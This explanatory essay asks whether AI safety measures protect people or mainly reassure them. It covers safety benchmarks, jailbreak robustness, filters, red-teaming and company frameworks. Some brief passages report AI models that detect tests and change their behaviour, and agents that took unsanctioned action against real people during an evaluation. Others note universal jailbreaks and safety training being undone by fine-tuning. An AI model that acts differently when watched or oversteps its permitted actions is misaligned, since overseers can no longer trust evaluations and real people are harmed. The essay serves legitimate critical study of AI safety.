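Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. For comparison, they note that the average correlation between capability benchmarks is 67.5 percent. This is somewhat unfair to the safety benchmarks, because a benchmark usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another benchmark. Since the combined score accounts for 70.8 percent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at about √0.708, or 84 percent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like capability benchmarks, but Chatbot Arena only partly does.

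Scores on the WMDP biology test track capability about as closely as QuALITY scores do, but in the opposite direction. A more capable model will score worse unless the company does something about the model's dangerous knowledge, so the company cannot use the test to present general progress as safety.

A safety score can partly measure general ability, as some measures of calibration do. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a better Brier score, only because it is right more often. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower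 is better. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Across the language models tested, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure something besides capability. Rich companies may both build more capable models and spend more on making them safe, in which case scores on a good safety benchmark would also rise with capability. A researcher could separate the effects of safety work from those of capability by testing one model before and after applying a safety technique. Ren and colleagues accept this logic but prefer benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capability, because they think researchers too easily drop conventions like before-and-after testing.

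### When a better model is a safer one

Greater capability can itself make a model safer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is better off with an accurate answer, whether the accuracy comes from safety work or from more computing power. Ren and colleagues grant that capability improves properties such as truthfulness, but reply that it also makes a model more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, so the overall risk may not fall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but someone judging their safety might prefer GPT-2 because it cannot help design a weapon.

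The objection is right about some harms, but it does not show that a company's safety work achieved anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's old model gave dangerous advice in 5 percent of its answers about medicines and its new model does so in 2 percent, but the new model's rate would have been 2.5 percent without the safety team's work. The rate fell by three percentage points, and the safety team accounts for only half a point of that. If the company credits the whole improvement to its safety programme, it is safetywashing, even though its customers are safer.

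### Later checks on safety benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 asked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. In one of them, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks generally agreed with one another. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or even ranked models in opposite orders. The researchers caution that a word like "bias" may cover several different things, so weak agreement does not show that the tests are bad. However, it allows a company to choose among benchmarks with the same label and report the most flattering result.

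BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. It asks questions such as which of two people who go to the gym together, Maria or John, is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings for accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a 76.8 percent correlation between capability and scores on the BBQ questions that do contain enough information to answer. They criticised Google DeepMind for treating such results as a measure of safety.

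Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or using software. One, R-Judge, gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its headline figure, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model finds (recall):

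*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A program that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69 on these records. Its precision would be 0.527, because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, and its recall would be 1. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models whose answers the researchers could score, although the program cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones. If accuracy were calculated separately for safe and unsafe records and then averaged, the program would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

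Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, whether or not it refuses, so an agent that tries to do harm but fails through incompetence looks safe. Among 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm but last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. The researchers do not expect tests of different behaviours to agree, but a customer who chose an agent by a single "safety score" would choose differently depending on the test. Wang and colleagues say these results are exploratory. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks when they tested seven models (a correlation of −0.64) vanished when they tested 18 (+0.02). Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is also small, so slight differences between their correlations deserve little weight.

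### Filters and refusals

Researchers can test filters and refusals more directly by trying to defeat them. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of such work by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has evaluated more than 30 models. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These are techniques that get round a system's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier.

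The better safeguard made attacks take much more expert time but did not make them impossible. Like a seal on a medicine bottle, it may stop casual or unskilled attackers. The comparison no longer holds once someone finds a jailbreak, because others can copy it without repeating the work, and the AI Security Institute's attacks worked about equally well on both models once its experts had found them. Future attackers may also need less time than those experts did. The Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a February 2026 notice of an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

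Protection also varies with the company and the type of request, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas. The UK's AI Security Institute says differences in robustness usually depend on "how much company effort and resource" has gone into the defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Open-weight models are the hardest to protect because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filter. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Institute found this effective in models of proteins, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

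None of these results measures how much harm safeguards prevent. The Institute points out that a jailbroken model's answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) concludes that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms".

An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose that 1,000 people each make a harmful request and a company's filter blocks 900 of them. Half of those 900 then get the same help from another model or a website. The filter has prevented:

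*0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45*

or 45 percent of the 1,000 requests from succeeding, although the company could truthfully advertise a block rate of 90 percent. If it improved the filter to block 99 percent, the share prevented would rise only to 49.5 percent. If other sources became stricter, so that only a quarter of blocked users got help elsewhere, it would rise to 67.5 percent with the original filter. Beyond a certain point, the company's own filter matters less than its competitors' filters.

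Even the 45 percent figure measures requests rather than harm. Many of the people who give up may be curious students, and the 100 who get through may include the most determined attackers. The value of stopping a request also depends on how much the answer would have helped an attacker.

### How much an unfiltered model helps

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of whether language models help novices with biology tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the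 filters that block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. On this result alone, the filter in the example would have prevented nothing, because the help it blocked had no measurable effect.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With so few people finishing, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI. At the top of that range, AI would raise the rate from 6.6 to about 17.2 percent. A filter that kept 45 percent of novices from getting this help would then prevent about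 4.8 successes for every 100 who tried:

*(17.2 − 6.6) × 0.45 ≈ 4.8*

For a danger as severe as a deliberate epidemic, that would be a large benefit.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

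The trial did not test experts or organised groups, and it did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial therefore does not show that biological filters are unnecessary, but it does show that people can misjudge the danger a filter addresses. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 12 to 27 percent. During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

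Benchmark scores could lead people to overestimate the danger a model poses. The AI Security Institute reports that leading models far outscore people with doctorates on its biology questions, but answering those questions doesn't require the practical skill of keeping cells alive. To estimate how much protection a filter provides, researchers need evidence about both how well it works and how large the danger is.

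### Labels and reminders

Filters work largely out of sight, but other AI safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated images and text and reminders that a chatbot is not human, inform the public directly. These safeguards protect people only if the information reaches them and changes what they do.

For a label, that depends first on how often it appears. If some fake images carry labels, viewers may start to trust the ones without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people believe 40 percent of the fake images they see when there are no labels. After labelling begins, they believe 20 percent of fakes with a label and 50 percent of fakes without one. If labels appear on 30 percent of fakes, the share that people believe is:

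*0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%*

Labelling has made people slightly easier to fool, although every label was accurate and worked as intended. On these figures, labelling helps only if more than a third of fakes are labelled. Finding out whether it helps requires both an audit to measure how many fakes are labelled and an experiment to measure how labels change people's belief in labelled and unlabelled images. The experiment would also have to include genuine images, since labels that made people distrust everything would reduce belief in fakes too.

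Companies can choose where to display a reminder that a chatbot is not human, so coverage is less of a problem, but users may already know that it isn't human. Attachment to a chatbot may also depend more on feelings than on a mistaken belief. In a survey of 2,028 people in the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute found that 33 percent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4 percent did so daily. When the companion app CharacterAI stopped working, negative posts in an online community of its users rose sharply, and some described symptoms of withdrawal.

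Maeda and Buening (2026) argue in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* that a chatbot's human-like features both encourage attachment and keep people using the product, so the harm comes from the product working as intended. In their view, disclosures and personality adjustments shift responsibility to the user while leaving the cause in place. They call this "safety theater" and want outside regulation instead.

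Their argument gives a reason to doubt that reminders are enough, but it does not measure their effects. A company could do so by randomly showing reminders to some users and not others, then comparing how attached, lonely or dependent each group becomes. It should also check for harm, because repeated reminders might distress a lonely person. Checking whether the chatbot tells the truth about itself is a smaller task. The AI Security Institute introduced a benchmark for this in June 2026, covering speech and text in five languages, but an honest answer does not by itself show that users are protected.

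### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Red-teaming came to AI from military exercises and computer security. An American presidential order on AI safety mentioned it eight times. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) then asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether it was a "silver bullet" or security theatre. They reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and found little agreement on what red-teaming meant or who should do it.

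All six red-teaming exercises uncovered harmful behaviour, some of which more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led a company to withhold its model. The companies proposed or made changes instead, but often published too little for outsiders to judge whether those changes worked. Feffer and colleagues call red-teaming theatre when it is used as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries, though they accept that companies may use it well in private.

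A red-teaming exercise can also miss a danger because of how the organisers set it up. Temporary workers recruited online had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Experts had longer, in two cases as part of testing that went on for six or seven months, and explored different risks. A clean result therefore means little without the details of the test. Feffer and colleagues offer a long list of questions for organisers, and these are the ones that matter most for interpreting a result:

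| What the organisers should specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The version of the model and the safeguards switched on | A result for one version may not apply to the product on sale |
| The harm and the kind of attacker | A model that resists requests for insults may still leak private data |
| The testers' expertise, time and access | A real attacker may have more of all three |
| What would count as a failure, decided beforehand | Otherwise the company can call any result reassuring |
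| Who must fix the faults and how they will check the repair | Finding a fault protects nobody until someone deals with it |

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most red-teaming exercises focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models, and treats red-teaming as a small part of what safety requires. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's own exercises, also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current methods work.

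An average failure rate, which covert tests at airports measure, is less informative for AI filters. An attacker can try thousands of times to defeat a filter, and one success may give him a method that works every time. The time a skilled tester needs to find the first reliable jailbreak, which the AI Security Institute measured, is therefore a better measure.

Airport screening staff did much better in announced reviews than in covert tests, and AI tests have a similar problem. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that pre-release tests do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world. Testers can try to make a test look like ordinary use,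 but they also need to compare its results with what the model does after release.

Testing can itself be dangerous if the test environment does not contain the system. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. The Institute later tightened the security of its tests.

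## AI companies' promises and safety frameworks

An AI company can promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Keeping that promise requires a procedure that specifies who runs the tests, what result counts as failure and who has the authority to stop a release. The procedure reduces risk only if it leads the company to act more safely than it otherwise would have. Showing that the promise made anyone safer therefore requires evidence that the company set up the procedure and that the procedure changed what the company did.

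Several companies have promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Restricting which employees can open the files is a procedure, and its effect is how much it lowers the chance of theft compared with the precautions the company would have taken anyway to guard its most valuable property.

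### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, security and research on risks to society. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator supported by enough evidence.

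The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of their decisions, and the whole team then settled the rest. Since companies earned about half the points, two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The vague wording of the commitments therefore left a good deal to the scorers' judgement.

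Individual indicators show more clearly what a point is worth:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 | Companies advertise this anyway |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 | Membership of a government consortium was enough |
| Share information on risks through such a forum | 7 of 16 | Whether anyone used the information |
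| Share information with government | 2 of 16 | Private sharing may leave no public trace |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | Whether the teams have ever stopped a release |

Companies did best on watermarking or otherwise marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2 percent. Many got full marks because they made no audio or image models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because no company earned more than two of the three available points. The other five companies could therefore have earned at most 10 of the 48 total points, or 20.8 percent.

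A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

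The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

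### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, grades companies against its own standards as well as their promises. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The experts had public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers, all from before 4 June 2026. The Institute averaged the experts' grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

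| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
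| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for "existential safety", which is how well a company is preparing to keep control of much more capable systems. A company can publish more documents within months, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of such systems.

Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The scores also do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Some of the experts are outspoken critics of the industry, and a panel with different views might have graded the same documents differently, though that is no reason to dismiss these grades.

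Where the experts' comments identify a missing procedure, they are more useful than the letters. The experts found nothing in xAI's framework that links crossing a risk threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. All three companies have published frameworks, but an outsider cannot tell whether a bad test result would stop a release.

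The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model neared a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

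Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

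Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, dropping its earlier commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new text (Anthropic, 2026) instead provides for a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of planned work, published risk reports and outside review of those reports.

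Anthropic's explanation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, was "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* discusses this as a collective action problem, in which a company that stops puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on and the danger remains. It also discusses perverse incentives under the old policy. A company that must stop when a test finds a dangerous ability, for example, has a reason not to look hard for it.

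The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he granted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

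Some people thought the policy was binding because Anthropic's staff had given them that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had told him so more than a dozen times and had urged him to hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he thought had been consistent. If his account is right, the company followed its policy as written, but its staff promised more than the policy did.

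Whether the change made anyone less safe is a different question. The protective value of a pledge to pause depends on how often the pledge would change what the company does:

*protective value = chance of reaching the threshold × (chance of pausing with the pledge − chance of pausing without it) × harm that a pause prevents*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold without adequate safeguards. If it does, it has a 50 percent chance of pausing if it made the pledge and a 30 percent chance if it did not. The pledge therefore has a 4 percent chance of causing a pause. If rivals carry on and the pause prevents only a tenth of the harm, the pledge prevents, on average, 0.4 percent of the harm that reaching the threshold would cause. If the pause led rivals to stop too and so prevented 60 percent of the harm, the pledge would prevent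 2.4 percent.

Anthropic's argument about competition implies that a pause by one company would prevent little harm. Its critics fear that the pledge never made a pause much more likely, because the company could revise it as soon as it became a burden. If both are right, the old pledge gave little protection, and dropping it mainly removed false assurance, which would make the new policy more honest but no safer. But a pledge can influence other companies. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not, and a company that gives up its pledge loses a good argument for rivals to adopt one.

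The company also now revises the policy more often. The changelog lists four revisions in the 29 months up to and including version 3.0, and four more between then and 8 July 2026. Some of these may be improvements or corrections, but customers and journalists who rely on the policy have to keep checking which version applies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control. On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced dates for them, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

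| Layer | Promise in September | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them hacking into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
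| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates had passed when the companies and officials met, so in its first two months the accord had produced a timetable for setting up procedures. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported that the companies had also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. An auditor hired early could help write good standards, but would then be partly judging its own work. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned about this kind of conflict. She also objected that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Her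 firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her description of the gap is accurate. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, likewise notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method.

The signers were open about wanting to reassure people. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits companies to develop technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. Neither statement makes the accord a reassurance measure, because real protection could also increase confidence. The signers may also have hoped to put off binding rules, although the text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".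 Their motives will be easier to judge if an auditor finds a serious fault and repairing it would delay a profitable model.

### The case that frameworks are mainly reassurance

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and red-teaming cannot deliver what AI companies' safety claims imply. In their view, people accept these claims because of the routines that surround them.

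In the most common method of alignment, people rank a model's answers to the same question. Developers use the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method can fail because people may rank answers carelessly or inconsistently, the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from the rankings, and no set of questions can cover everything a general-purpose model can do.

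Testing cannot cover every case. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem with ordinary software, where every yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths through a program. A program with 60 such branches in a row has 2⁶⁰ paths, and checking them all at a million tests a second would take some 36,500 years. Testers therefore check a sample and predict how the program will behave in the rest, and the prediction may be wrong in just the cases an attacker looks for. Even a well-trained model can lose its safeguards later. Researchers whom Spelda and Stritecky cite undid a model's safety training by training it on fewer than 100 further examples.

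Governments wanted assurances, and Spelda and Stritecky say that companies responded with a routine. They admitted the limits of their tools, announced research to overcome them, and presented alignment and red-teaming as responsible practice in the meantime. Spelda and Stritecky borrow the political scientist Didier Bigo's term "(in)securitization" for how organisations use such routines to gain the standing to say what is safe. In their view, the routine succeeded when President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, gave red-teaming a central place.

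The first half of this argument is convincing, but it sets a high standard. Hardly any safety measure comes with a guarantee, and a seat belt that saves half the people who would otherwise die is worth wearing. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite evidence that filters make models harder to misuse. Because the tools don't guarantee safety, companies should claim less for them, but how much protection they give remains an open question.

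The second half, on why people believe the claims, has little evidence to support it. The paper interprets company statements and government documents but does not measure what officials or the public believed before and after reading them. Officials may have known that red-teaming would miss things and chosen it because it was the best method available.

### What a promise makes possible

Defenders of frameworks can reply that a published promise gives other people a standard to enforce. A year after the 2023 commitments, for example, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues could build their scoring system only because the companies had signed commitments. Anthropic's critics could also quote its policy against it.

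Employees can compare what their company says with what it does, but they need protection if they speak up. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for its written whistleblowing policy but says the company undermines the policy by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism.

American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that falsely says it has hired an auditor takes a legal risk. It takes much less risk by saying that its board committee "will aim to" meet, because a court would need more than an unmet aim to find deception.

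The best support for the defenders' reply comes from legislation. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Companies had voluntarily worked out what a framework should contain, so lawmakers had something to require. This benefit is limited if a law only requires a company to follow whatever framework it has published, because the company can then reduce its legal duty by publishing a weaker one.

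Defenders can also argue that when a harm has never happened, companies have to adopt a procedure before anyone can measure its effect. Nobody can count the disasters that a framework has prevented, and waiting for enough disasters to count would defeat its purpose. This argument is a good reason to adopt an unproven procedure, but it isn't evidence that the procedure works. The procedure must still pass Rae and Alexander's test of whether it can produce bad news that the people in charge would accept. On the Institute's account, xAI's framework fails this test because crossing a threshold has no consequences.

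### When companies have held models back

Anthropic's safety framework has affected how the company releases a model, which suggests that it is not only for show. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before because, after testing, it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had set that threshold in advance. This is good evidence that the procedure worked as designed, though it does not show how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

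OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to carry out more safety tests. Its researchers deliberately trained the model to be dangerous, judged that it still fell short of the "high" threshold in the company's framework, and released it in August. The framework gave them a specific threshold to test against before release. However, a delay of a few weeks was a small sacrifice, and the result allowed the release the company wanted.

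Companies have also held models back without a safety framework. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and did not publish its first safety framework until 2023. A company may therefore hold back a model because its leaders are worried, whatever it has promised. It may also have commercial reasons it would rather not mention, such as a product that is not ready.

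These cases suggest that safety frameworks are not purely for show, but they are weaker evidence that promises bind companies when it matters most. Companies accepted extra safeguards and short delays. Pausing for as long as safety required would have been a far greater sacrifice, and four of them weakened their pledges to do so. Outsiders complained, but the pledges stayed weak. To find out whether a framework caused a particular delay, an investigator would need the company's internal record of the decision, showing who wanted to release the model, which threshold prevented it and who made the final decision.

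### Whether the public is reassured

The frameworks do not seem to have reassured most Americans. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 55 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed that year said the same. Experts are far more likely to have heard of the companies' commitments, so their similar answers suggest that knowing about the promises does little to build trust, although experts also differ from the public in many other ways. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

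Both surveys came before Anthropic changed its policy and before the White House accord, so they cannot show how either event affected trust. They also cannot show how worried people would have been if companies had promised nothing. A researcher could test the accord's effect on trust by giving a random half of a sample a plain description of it, including the fact that it is voluntary, and then asking everyone how much they trust the companies that signed it.

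If safety frameworks don't convince the public, companies may intend them for other audiences. A framework can reassure a business customer choosing a supplier, an investor worried about lawsuits, or a legislator deciding whether a new law is necessary. False reassurance would matter most for the legislator, who might then decide against a stronger rule and leave everyone without it.

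## Rules that tie a safety measure to its evidence

Legislators who doubt voluntary promises can write rules about evidence instead. Five rules would suit many kinds of safety measure, from shark nets to chatbot filters. Whoever runs the measure should state and fund the goal of reassuring people separately from the goal of protecting them, and say in advance what result would count as failure. An independent party with adequate access should test the measure. The measure should end on a fixed date unless the evidence supports renewing it, and the public should see the results along with their uncertainty. Governments and companies have tried parts of all five rules, with mixed success.

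### Why ineffective measures survive

If an official removes a safety measure and an incident follows, the public will probably blame her, even if the measure could not have prevented it. If she keeps the measure, she pays almost none of its cost, which falls on taxpayers and passengers or, with shark nets, on dolphins. For a measure that does nothing, her own stake in the decision is:

*added risk to her job = chance of an incident × (chance of dismissal if she removed the measure − chance of dismissal if she kept it)*

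Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an incident is 5 percent each year. After an incident, an official would have a 50 percent chance of losing her job if she had removed the safety measure and a 10 percent chance if she had kept it. Removing it therefore adds two percentage points (0.05 × 0.4) to her yearly risk of dismissal. Removal might save the public $10 million a year, but she would get little credit for it.

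This blame asymmetry helps explain why the premier of New South Wales paused the removal of shark nets. It may also explain why Japan's prefectures stopped testing young cattle only when they could all stop together and no single governor would stand out. Officials do end some measures, as the TSA did with its shoe rule, and the asymmetry is probably weaker when a measure directly inconveniences millions of voters.

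AI companies face different incentives because they pay for their own safeguards and lose money if those safeguards irritate customers or delay a release. A company may therefore drop a safeguard that works, so rules for companies have to make effective safeguards hard to abandon as well as make ineffective ones easier to end.

### Separate purposes and budgets

Under the first rule, an official has to justify spending on protection by the harm it prevents, and spending on reassurance by the fear or harmful avoidance it reduces. She cannot answer a bad test result by saying that the public likes the measure. Stating openly that a measure is meant to reassure also helps to satisfy the publicity condition.

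Japan accidentally came close to separate funding when the national subsidy for testing young cattle ended. Prefectural budgets then showed the cost of *anshin* (peace of mind), but the tests continued for another five years. Separate budgets show what a measure costs, but they don't require anyone to act on that information.

The rule is harder to apply when one measure both protects and reassures. If a visible checkpoint costs $5 million and a less conspicuous but otherwise equally protective one would cost $4 million, the official could attribute the extra $1 million to reassurance. But visibility may also deter attackers, in which case part of that $1 million buys protection. Officials also have a motive to classify all the spending as protection, because that is easier to defend.

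### Naming the failing result in advance

People can explain away almost any bad result after seeing it, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did with the rising pressure in their drill pipe. They can also keep testing until they get a good result. Suppose a useless filter has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. A company that runs five independent tests and reports the best will have a pass to report 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The rule prevents this if the company specifies the test, the passing score and the consequence of failure before it begins.

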